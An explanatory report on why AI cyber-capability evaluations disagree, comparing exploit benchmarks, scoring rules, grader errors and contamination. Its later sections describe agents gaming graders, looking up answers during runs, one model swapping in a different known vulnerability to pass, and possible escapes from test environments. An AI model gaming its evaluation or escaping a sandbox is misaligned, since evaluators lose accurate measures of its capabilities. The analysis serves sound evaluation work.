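# Why Evaluations of AI Hacking Ability Disagree, and How to Weigh Them

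## What cyber capability tests measure and who runs them

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into attacks. Developers run them before releasing a model, governments run them to learn how a release would affect security, and universities and security companies run their own. The results often conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a testing firm that worked with OpenAI to examine the same model, wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target (roughly, a system with its production defences switched on).

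Both statements can be true because the tests behind them use different targets and different rules for what counts as success. Anyone deciding how much weight to give each statement has to know what kind of test produced it.

### The agent under test

Evaluators rarely test a language model by itself, because it can only produce text. To attack a computer, the model needs software that runs its text as commands, returns the results and lets it try again. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Together they make an agent, a system that can work through many steps towards a goal. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the terms in much the same way. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra, on hacking puzzles, the scaffold gave the model a Linux machine with common attack tools installed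 and a way to run commands on it much as a person would.

A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks, lists its results by pair: Claude Mythos Preview in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, which was built by a competitor, Anthropic. Some of the difference between two pairs' scores may come from the scaffold.

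### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the program's memory. An exploit is a program or input that turns the weakness into unauthorised access or code execution. Finding a vulnerability, called discovery, is separate work from building an exploit, and the research group Epoch AI considered the two separately when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a clear jump in exploit development, but it could not tell how much of a surge in reported vulnerabilities came from the model and how much from companies' extra spending on the search.

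Many real flaws never lead to attacks. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a test on current software and devices, points out that the vulnerable code may not run in the deployed version, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may give the attacker nothing useful. The number of bugs a model finds is therefore weak evidence of whether it can carry out attacks. Conversely, a model that exploits bugs supplied by the tester might not have found them on its own.

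CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, tests something between the two skills. The agent gets a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. It doesn't search for the flaw from scratch or gain control of anything. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* documents a version that outsiders can run, hosted in a public UK government code repository.

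Evaluators also sort flaws by who knows about them. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, and an N-day is one that is already public. N-days are convenient for testers, who know that the bug is there and can check the model's work against it, but the model's training data may have included information about the bug.

The labels "zero-day" and "N-day" can mislead. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on real web applications, in what it calls the "zero-day" configuration, meaning only that the prompt left out the description of the flaw. The flaws were public, so by the usual definition they were N-days. A task can also change category over time, because once a flaw found in FrontierCyber becomes public, the same task tests N-day exploitation. Irregular therefore dates each version of the suite and warns against comparing one model's June run with another's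 September run, even on the same version.

### From puzzles to real software

The earliest evaluations used multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, came next, borrowed from human hacking contests. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, where the solver can reach it only by breaking in, so retrieving it proves success. OpenAI's set for GPT-5.5 covered web applications, reverse engineering, attacks on running programs, cryptography and a miscellaneous group. An in-house expert judged whether each task required high-school, college or professional skill, and by then OpenAI reported only the professional ones. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need, up to an expert level that typically takes more than ten years to reach. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*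 reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and that the remaining times are estimates.

A CTF is easy to repeat, and its result is clear. But a speaker from AISI, in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, said CTFs lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. The puzzles are also no longer hard for the strongest models. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both its CTF set and CVE-Bench because they were saturated and no longer separated strong models from one another, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

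David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, goes further in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), calling the public benchmarks of late 2025 "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but OpenAI's retirement of tests also supports it. His criticism doesn't apply to every later benchmark. When ExploitGym was released in May 2026, the best agent solved only 157 of its 898 tasks.

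ExploitGym is one of a family of tests that provide real programs with real past flaws and leave the rest to the model. A cyber range is instead a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach an objective. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's two ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI starts the agent with a foothold inside a small network that nobody is defending, so success there doesn't show that the agent can break in or stay hidden.

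The format closest to a real attack uses current software or a physical device with no planted flaw. In FrontierCyber, Irregular fixes the system, the security objective and the agent's starting position, but lets the agent choose its route. OpenAI's in-house experts did something similar with Astra, supervising it in a lab as it worked on a browser and an operating system. A tester who plants a bug knows that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is, but nobody knows either in advance with live software, so a failure may mean that the model was weak or that the target was secure.

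### Who does the testing

Developers have the most access to their own models. They can test unreleased versions, switch off refusals and pay for long runs. To test Astra, OpenAI used four public benchmarks, two internal ones, its own experts and Irregular. Developers also have the largest stake in the results, but it isn't obvious which way this biases them. A finding of danger can delay a launch and require costly safeguards, but it also advertises a powerful product. Epoch AI notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do.

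The most prominent government institutes are AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI has run evaluations since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its trends report. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both institutes two checkpoints (saved versions) of the model, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. In July 2026, Axios reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

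Developers also bring in specialist testing firms. Irregular, for example, builds private test suites that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic use. Academics tend to publish benchmarks that others can run, while security companies often build tests for their own use. The networking company Cisco built an internal test in July 2026 because it had no better way to measure its new security models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Cisco is therefore both a developer and a security company, and it is not the only evaluator that fits two descriptions.

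### How independent an outside test is

Results that count as independent often involve the labs. An outsider who wants to test a model before release, or without its safeguards, needs the developer's permission. One person quoted by Axios said that, as a result, "you have to stay on their good side", and attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same dependence. Developers sometimes help make the tests too. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored ExploitGym, although Wang and colleagues state that the academics designed it. Outside evaluators also work with each other. AISI and Irregular jointly produced the findings in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, so agreement between those two is not always independent confirmation.

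Developers sometimes publish outside testers' results. The GPT-5.5 results from Irregular, CAISI and AISI all appear in OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch. To compare models on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private suite of long attack scenarios, Epoch AI had to collect scores from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores were comparable.

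Outside testing still has value, because an outside team can choose tasks that the developer didn't and can reach a less dramatic conclusion, as Irregular did on Astra. But "independent" is a coarse label, and it is more useful to know who wrote the tasks, who ran the model and who controlled access.

Tests also differ in whether their tasks are public. Outsiders can inspect and rerun a public test, which helps them catch mistakes, but its tasks may end up in training data. A private test is harder to train on but also harder to check. For example, XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, released results for six models from an internal web-hacking benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm any further details of how the benchmark worked.

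A single test can also combine public and private material. For its private update of ExploitBench, a benchmark on flaws in a browser component, OpenAI chose publicly disclosed vulnerabilities newer than Astra's training data. SRE-Bench, a public benchmark on reverse engineering, takes its tasks from 19 programs that its makers developed privately.

| Test | Who holds it | Where scores have appeared | Are the tasks public? |
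|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Academic researchers, with developers' help | Wang and colleagues; OpenAI | Yes |
| AISI's narrow task suite | AISI | AISI; OpenAI | AISI withholds details of high-risk tasks |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Irregular; documents from four developers | No |
| ExploitBench, internal update | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, but the vulnerabilities are |

### One attempt or many

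Even two teams that test the same agent on the same tasks can publish very different numbers, because models don't succeed every time and the teams may score repeated attempts differently. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, while pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try, so its pass@1 is 20%. The chance that it fails sixteen tries in a row is 0.8^16, or about 3%. Its pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen tries succeeds, is therefore about 97%.

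Tasks in real suites differ in difficulty, so pass@1 alone doesn't determine pass@16. A model that solves the same fifth of the tasks on every try and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 20%, because retrying doesn't help. If tries are independent, a pass@1 of 20% is compatible with any pass@16 from 20% to about 97%. Converting one score into the other requires results for each task, which evaluators often don't publish.

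OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5 on expert-level tasks. If the model had the same two-in-three chance of solving every task, five independent tries would have given a pass@5 score of 99.6%. The model probably could not solve a few of the tasks however often it tried, but this is only a guess because the two scores have error margins of 13 to 16 points.

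AISI usually reports averages over single attempts. OpenAI has often used more generous measures. On its CTF set, it reported pass@12, drawn from 16 runs of each puzzle. On its cyber ranges, it counted a scenario as passed if the model completed it at least once in 16 trials, which amounts to pass@16. For example, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's corporate range in one of ten pre-launch attempts, which AISI counts as a 10% success rate but which would be a pass under OpenAI's rule for its own ranges.

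OpenAI doesn't always count this way. It scored CVE-Bench at pass@1, reasoning that consistency affects an attacker's costs and the chance of evading systems that watch for repeated attempts. For Astra, it reported both pass@1 and pass@4 on SRE-Bench. The better measure depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Someone working on a private copy of a program can keep retrying, so pass@k fits, but an intruder in a monitored network may get only one try.

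Two evaluators may disagree about a model because they chose different tasks or counted success differently. They may have tested different checkpoints, or only one may have tested the model with safeguards on. They may also have set different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write in one attempt. One team may have put more work into elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have cheated during the run. The sample may also be too small to distinguish the two scores.

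## Public exploit benchmarks and their scoring rules

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it had no public benchmark hard enough to measure how well the model built exploits. By late May 2026 it had two, ExploitGym and the smaller ExploitBench. Both use real flaws that maintainers have already fixed, and Mythos Preview came first on both. Its lead over GPT-5.5 ranged from slight to overwhelming, depending on what counted as success.

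### What an ExploitGym task involves

An ExploitGym task starts after someone has found the flaw. Wang and colleagues give the agent the vulnerable program's source code and build scripts, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. They normally withhold the patch, which would reveal the cause. The agent must turn the triggering input into an exploit that works against a separate remote copy of the program, which it can reset at any time. It gets one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit.

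Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs ("userspace software") from 161 open-source projects. Another 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Testers can switch two defences on or off for each kind of target. One is always a form of address randomisation, which moves code and data around in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. The other depends on the target. Userspace programs have a check for overwritten memory, V8 has a sandbox that confines memory corruption, and the kernel has a limit on how much of it an unprivileged user can reach. The headline results come from runs with the defences off.

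To score, an agent must first read a freshly generated flag on the target, which it can do only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge then reads the record of the run and rejects it if the agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the task or reproduced a known public exploit. There is no partial credit, so an agent that gains control of a program's memory but never runs its own code scores zero.

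### Counting the same runs in different ways

| Model and scaffold | Exploited the intended flaw | Captured any flag | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Claude Code | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Under the official count, Mythos Preview solved 37 more tasks than GPT-5.5, a lead of 31%. If any captured flag counted, the lead would be 16 tasks, or 8%.

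The better count depends on what the reader wants to know. A defender assessing the severity of a particular bug needs the official count. Someone worried about break-ins in general has less reason to care which flaw the agent used, and by the flag count GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. But the flag count also has a weakness. Many targets are old versions of software with other, easier flaws, and Wang and colleagues note that the agent may already know about some of them.

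The official count also depends on the judge. Most models had two judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, and people settled their disagreements. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and only the Claude judge graded those. In an audit of 58 runs that experts had labelled by hand, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes. The Claude judge made two, accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw in two of the 28 runs that had one. If it accepted the same share of Mythos Preview's wrong-flaw exploits, about five of the 157 successes should not have counted. This estimate is rough because the sample is tiny, but it is much smaller than the 37-task gap.

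It is less clear whether both models had the same instructions. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, while Cheng and colleagues say the prompts were identical for all models. Two of the Anthropic researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, worked on both publications.

The ranking also depends on the kind of target. Mythos Preview has the higher total and led by 107 to 71 on userspace programs and by 38 to 27 on V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws, 22 to 12. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced ability, partly because kernel memory is hard to predict and a crash leaves little information. But userspace programs affect the total most because they make up 58% of the tasks. If the three kinds of target had equal weight, Mythos Preview's lead would fall from 4.1 percentage points to 2.6.

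Switching the defences on has the opposite effect, widening Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues reran every successful task with standard defences, and most of the exploits failed. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on three, while the other four models succeeded on none. Mythos Preview had led GPT-5.5 by less than a third with the defences off, but now had more than twice as many successes. It led by 25 to ten on userspace programs and 17 to three on V8, but GPT-5.5 stayed ahead on the kernel, by eight to three. These figures are minimums, since the researchers didn't rerun tasks that an agent had failed with the defences off.

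### Longer runs and a new version

The two-hour limit is short for the strongest agents. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues also tried a six-hour limit, but because of the cost they tested only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks within half an hour and then stopped improving. Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past two hours and showed no clear plateau.

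Together, the models solved 190 different tasks in their two-hour runs, going by the overlaps the paper lists, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. GPT-5.5 didn't get the extra time, so nobody knows whether Mythos Preview's lead would have grown or shrunk.

OpenAI has since moved to an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks. The original let agents download software packages through a filtered connection, while the new version keeps them offline, which leaves less room for run-time cheating and for escapes from the test environment. OpenAI also replaced the time limit with a token cap. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that with these changes GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 30.3%. It also lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, although a footnote attributes that score to Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

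These percentages are not comparable with the 17.5% that Mythos Preview's 157 successes represent. The missing tasks make little difference, since leaving out all 29 would only raise Mythos Preview's score to 18.1% even if it had failed every one. Test conditions can matter far more. GPT-5.5's 120 successes amount to 13.4%, but in June 2026 OpenAI gave it 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That works out at 233 of 898 tasks, so OpenAI was probably still using the original set. A different time limit, scaffold, number of attempts or checkpoint could explain why the score nearly doubled. OpenAI's results for Astra have a similar problem, because they don't separate the effect of going offline from that of longer runs.

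### Partial credit on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores attempts to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in V8 on a ladder of 16 steps. Unlike an all-or-nothing score, the ladder shows where a failed attempt broke down. The first two steps are for reaching the faulty code and the next three for triggering the flaw. Four more are for gaining limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, and five for reaching memory or information outside it. The last two are for taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice.

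The agent gets the patch but no triggering input, almost the reverse of what ExploitGym provides. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours or dollars because AI providers differ in speed and price. They also left the sandbox and V8's other release defences switched on. The target is still only the engine, though, and OpenAI cautions that attacking it is not the same as attacking the full browser.

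Automatic checks verify each step, without an AI judge. For the harder steps, an exploit has to work under three random memory layouts, so an unreliable one may get no credit. The check for running code is also stricter than ExploitGym's, because it rejects some methods that would capture a flag there but don't match what a remote attacker would have to do to a deployed browser.

When every model used the same plain scaffold, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and none of the eight publicly available models did so on any. GPT-5.5 did so on one when it used its own scaffold, Codex CLI. A model got credit for a step if it succeeded in any of three runs. Cheng and colleagues reported 21 for Mythos Preview because they added three more runs, in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up.

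GPT-5.5 looks far weaker relative to Mythos Preview here than on ExploitGym, where it had 120 successes to Mythos Preview's 157. Most of the disagreement comes from the defences. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview led by 17 to 3, much closer to Lee and Brumley's result. On their ladder, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 vulnerabilities but got outside it on only two, while Mythos Preview gained some control inside on 35 and got outside on 21.

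Under an all-or-nothing rule, all eight public models would have scored zero in the plain scaffold. Partial credit separates GPT-5.5 from Claude Haiku 4.5, which never gained control of memory. This distinction helps anyone watching for approaching danger, because the next release of a model that regularly reaches the sandbox may get through it. But the ladder has only 41 tasks, all in one program, so it is less precise and much narrower than ExploitGym. If the 41 were a random sample of similar flaws, Mythos Preview's 18 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 59%.

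### Rescoring and rerunning ExploitBench

OpenAI reduces the ladder to a single percentage. It gives the model five attempts at each vulnerability, counts the distinct steps achieved across them and divides by 16. If any attempt runs arbitrary code, the model gets full marks for that vulnerability. OpenAI then averages the scores for all 41 vulnerabilities.

A model that triggered every flaw but got no further would complete five of the 16 steps each time. It would score 31% without producing an exploit, but the same performance on ExploitGym would score zero.

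By this measure GPT-5.6 Sol scores 78.5%. This revised figure shouldn't be compared with the one in Sol's system card, because OpenAI has since changed its metric to match the public leaderboard more closely and updated the infrastructure that runs the tests. OpenAI says these changes raised scores slightly overall. It also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

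Seemingly small changes to a metric that gives credit for each step can have a large effect on scores. Suppose a model runs arbitrary code on half of the vulnerabilities, but has separately demonstrated only 12 of the 16 steps on each of these. Giving full marks for code execution would raise its score by 12.5 percentage points.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement at the frontier. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score, and Astra scored 39% on an internal version with fresh vulnerabilities.

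Government testers have also used ExploitBench. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to make available for anyone to download. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable downloadable model for cyber tasks. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

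On that scale, Kimi K3 scored just under half as high as the leading models. The gap was wider in finished exploits, since Kimi K3 ran arbitrary code on none of the 41 vulnerabilities and the leading models did so on 20 on average. If the institutes used OpenAI's formula, those 20 were worth about 49 of the leaders' 76 points, and the other 27 came from partial credit. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial credit and corresponds to about five of the 16 steps per vulnerability.

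Refusals probably don't explain the gap. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. Other settings are harder to compare because the joint assessment gives no turn limit, number of attempts or scaffold for its ExploitBench runs. Lee and Brumley used 300 turns and the best of three runs, and OpenAI pooled five attempts. The assessment's 76.2% is close to OpenAI's 78.5% for Sol, but without those details it can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's figure. Within the assessment, the gap between none and 20 is too large to be explained by modest differences in set-up.

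UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. But they found the same ordering on AISI's 32-step corporate network range, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached 28.5.

### Grader error and achievable ceilings

A benchmark's check of whether an answer is valid can also be wrong. The best measurements of this come from *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which the agent has to find an input that triggers a real flaw but doesn't have to build an exploit. Its 344 tasks come from V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey and the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error to produce, and it has 90 minutes.

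A crash doesn't prove that the agent found the right flaw, so a grader that accepts any crash gives credit for unrelated bugs. CyberGym and similar benchmarks are stricter and require the input to crash the vulnerable version of the software but not the patched one. This rule rejects some correct answers, for example when a neighbouring bug still crashes the patched version. Lee and colleagues instead run each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and have a language model judge whether the evidence points to the intended flaw.

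They then checked all three methods against labels they had assigned by hand. The results for the three strongest agents on the 103 V8 tasks were as follows.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash counts | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| Crash before the patch, none after | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Correct count, by hand | 49 | 36 | 23 |

GPT-5.5's true lead over Opus 4.6 was 26 tasks, but the stricter rule reduced it to one and put Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4. Across all models and targets, this rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes, or 44%. The strongest agents lost the most, so a benchmark with such a grader would understate progress among the most capable models.

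The language-model judge did much better. Across all targets, it wrongly accepted four runs and wrongly rejected 13, and it made no mistakes on either browser engine. But when OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro's public grader, it found that the grader couldn't accurately trace crashes to the intended source files, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI added a second agent that audits each run and tests whether repairing those files stops the crash, and reported the improvement to the maintainers.

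The two findings are hard to reconcile because OpenAI used the May 2026 version of the benchmark, whose 183 tasks all concern the browser engines. The grader may have changed before Lee and colleagues measured its accuracy on the larger version. OpenAI's newer models may also produce inputs that are harder to attribute than those from the paper's six models. Until someone settles this, Astra's 85.4% and Sol's 79.1% are best read as scores under OpenAI's own grader. The published 58.4% for GPT-5.5 comes from a different grader and different tasks.

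When a run hits the time limit, Lee and colleagues give credit for any valid input the agent had already produced, and they calculate the headline rate over all tasks, finished or not. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks and solved only one of those, which left it at 22.3% overall. Its success rate over the runs it finished was 61.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5's 48.0%. The higher figure overstates Opus 4.6's ability, because hard tasks tend to take longer and so are more likely to be left out when only finished runs count.

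Privileges made an even larger difference. Any user of a machine can exploit some kernel flaws, while others require administrator rights, known as root. In early runs, the researchers graded every exploit as root. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user can reach, but 49 of them failed when the researchers replayed them without root. When the researchers then required exploits to work with ordinary privileges, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of 98 tasks. The early runs also had internet access, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to have been able to exploit these flaws without root all along, but to have often done so only when the rules required it.

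CyberGym's grader uses the rule that performed badly in this comparison, but it can't be wrong as often. If it rejected 44% of valid answers, no model could score much above 56%, but Neowin reported June 2026 scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version of GPT-5.5 for security work), 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Many of CyberGym's programs are smaller than a browser engine or a kernel, which may be why their patched versions run cleanly more often.

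Some of the remaining 14% may be out of reach for any model. Besides rejected answers, Lee and Brumley point to environments that change with age. CyberGym's tasks depend on outside software packages, and a flaw may behave differently when someone rebuilds the task with newer versions. The highest achievable score is unknown, but CyberGym already separates strong models poorly. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by 4 points on CyberGym and by almost 14 on ExploitGym.

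ExploitGym's highest achievable score is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Astra's 42.4% could therefore be closer to the maximum than it appears.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All four benchmarks give the agent a good deal of information about the flaw. SEC-bench Pro gives the least, so it comes closest to testing discovery. But it still reveals that a certain type of flaw exists in certain files, whereas someone attacking a browser engine has millions of lines of code to search and no guarantee of finding anything.

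High scores are therefore better evidence about N-days than about zero-days. They show that a model could help an attacker turn a published fix or bug report into a working exploit, which threatens anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. A real attack also takes more than an exploit that works in the laboratory, and Lee and Brumley list several things ExploitBench doesn't grade, including avoiding detection, keeping access afterwards and coping with an unknown software version. ExploitGym has no tasks on Windows, iOS or Android.

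The benchmarks have produced some incidental evidence that agents can discover flaws on their own. In ExploitGym, 69 of Mythos Preview's captured flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's came from something other than the intended exploit. The researchers read some of these runs and found that the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases, it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and looked for others. Agents working on SEC-bench Pro found two zero-days in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google, and a flaw in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. These cases show that agents can find flaws nobody pointed them to, but they don't yield a success rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws were present and most of the agents weren't looking for them.

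## Contamination and cheating in test results

Most public cyber benchmarks use flaws that someone has already found, fixed and often written about, so a model can get the same score by remembering an answer or looking it up as by solving the task itself. It can also get credit by satisfying the grader in a way the tester didn't intend. These problems all tend to make scores too high, but each needs a different remedy.

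### Three ways to inflate a score

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the test's tasks, its answers or closely related material. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on large parts of the public web, which include bug reports, patches and articles about how past attacks worked.

An agent can also find the answer while the test is running, for example in an online write-up. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, treat this as a separate problem because it can happen even when the task is newer than the model's training data. They call it "grader gaming" when an agent passes the automatic check without doing what the evaluator wanted.

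| Problem | Remedy | Drawback of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test material | Use flaws disclosed after training, or write private tasks | New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| Finding answers during a run | Cut off the internet and remove leftover solutions from the test machine | Real attackers have the internet |
| Getting past the grader | Tighten the checks and read the records of runs | Strict checks can reject valid answers |

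The inflation isn't equal for all models. A newer model's training data usually includes more about any given old flaw, so a test that uses a fixed set of old flaws can exaggerate progress from one generation to the next. A failed attempt to cheat can also lower a score, because an agent that uses its budget searching for the answer has less left for the task.

A contaminated score can still be evidence of how well a model can attack unpatched software, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the model can exploit flaws it has never seen.

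### The refreshed ExploitBench

OpenAI suspects, partly because of one run, that familiarity with old flaws inflated Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. According to the model's system card, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the vulnerability in the task, then recalled a different public vulnerability and used it to run its own code. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected this run for using the wrong flaw, but ExploitBench has no such judge. Contamination and this gap in the grading both contributed to the result.

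The fresh set on which Astra scored 39.0% consists of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original set, and OpenAI gives two figures for its score on the fresh one. OpenAI lists 5.5% in the table in its launch announcement, but says in a footnote that this is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. The higher figure is the better guide to what Sol can do.

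We can't attribute Astra's 61-point drop to contamination alone, because OpenAI also changed how it calculates the score. The original score pools five attempts, while the score on the new set is a code-execution rate. The new set has 20 vulnerabilities, so the share exploited at least once would have to be a multiple of 5%. The reported 39.0% is therefore probably an average over repeated attempts.

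The new way of counting could explain much of the drop, depending on how Astra's successes were spread across vulnerabilities. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every vulnerability, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.61^5, or about 92%, and the new way of counting would explain nearly all of the drop. If Astra instead succeeded almost every time on some vulnerabilities and never on the rest, the new way of counting would explain almost none of it. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but OpenAI hasn't published results for each vulnerability.

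Sol's scores are even harder to compare. Its 78.5% score includes partial credit for intermediate steps, which the new measure leaves out. The same calculation would turn its 11.5% into about 46% over five attempts, without partial credit.

The new tasks may also be harder. They come from 13 stable releases of Chrome and require the agent to run code in official Chrome builds as well as in V8, whereas the original covers only V8. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Astra's perfect score on the original suggests that it had no such limit.

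OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing Astra's average code-execution rate on the original 41 vulnerabilities, which it should be able to calculate from its existing runs. That would remove the difference in counting, but not the difference in difficulty.

Astra stayed ahead of Sol on the new set, and its score rose from about 1.3 times Sol's on the original to 3.4 times on the new set, using Sol's better figure. Some of this growth is to be expected, because Astra could not score above 100% on the original and Sol no longer got partial credit. It is reassuring that the ranking held, but the comparison covers only two models, both from OpenAI. Twenty vulnerabilities are also a small sample. If each counted as a single success or failure, a 39% score would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 21% to 60%.

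OpenAI reports that Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test. The model can't have learned about these from a published bug report or patch, so they are better evidence of skill than its score on old flaws, although two finds don't give a success rate.

### Privately written programs

A benchmark refreshed with newly disclosed vulnerabilities will need refreshing again once later models have trained on them. SRE-Bench avoids public material altogether. It tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Defenders need this skill to analyse malware, and attackers need it to study commercial software.

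*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists spent more than 5,000 hours building the benchmark. They wrote 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines of code: network protocols, games, file compressors, device firmware and harmless imitations of malware. They then compiled these with different settings and protections against analysis to produce 262 test programs. Each has six objectives, and a model must meet all six to solve it.

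| Model | Solved, as a share of graded runs | Solved, as a share of all 262 | Developer's own test, pass@1 | Developer's own test, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 56.9% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1 in the developer's test) | 26.9% | 22.9% | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The first two columns of scores come from the same runs, with safeguards on and limits on time and steps. For the first column, Spence and colleagues leave out runs that produced no gradable result. This excluded 81 of Astra's 262 runs, mostly because it refused. The second column counts unfinished tasks as failures, as does Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard for the test. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in the last two columns internally, without safeguards or a budget cap. In those tests, Claude Opus 5.5 came close to Astra,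 with 82.1% at pass@1 and 98.1% at pass@4.

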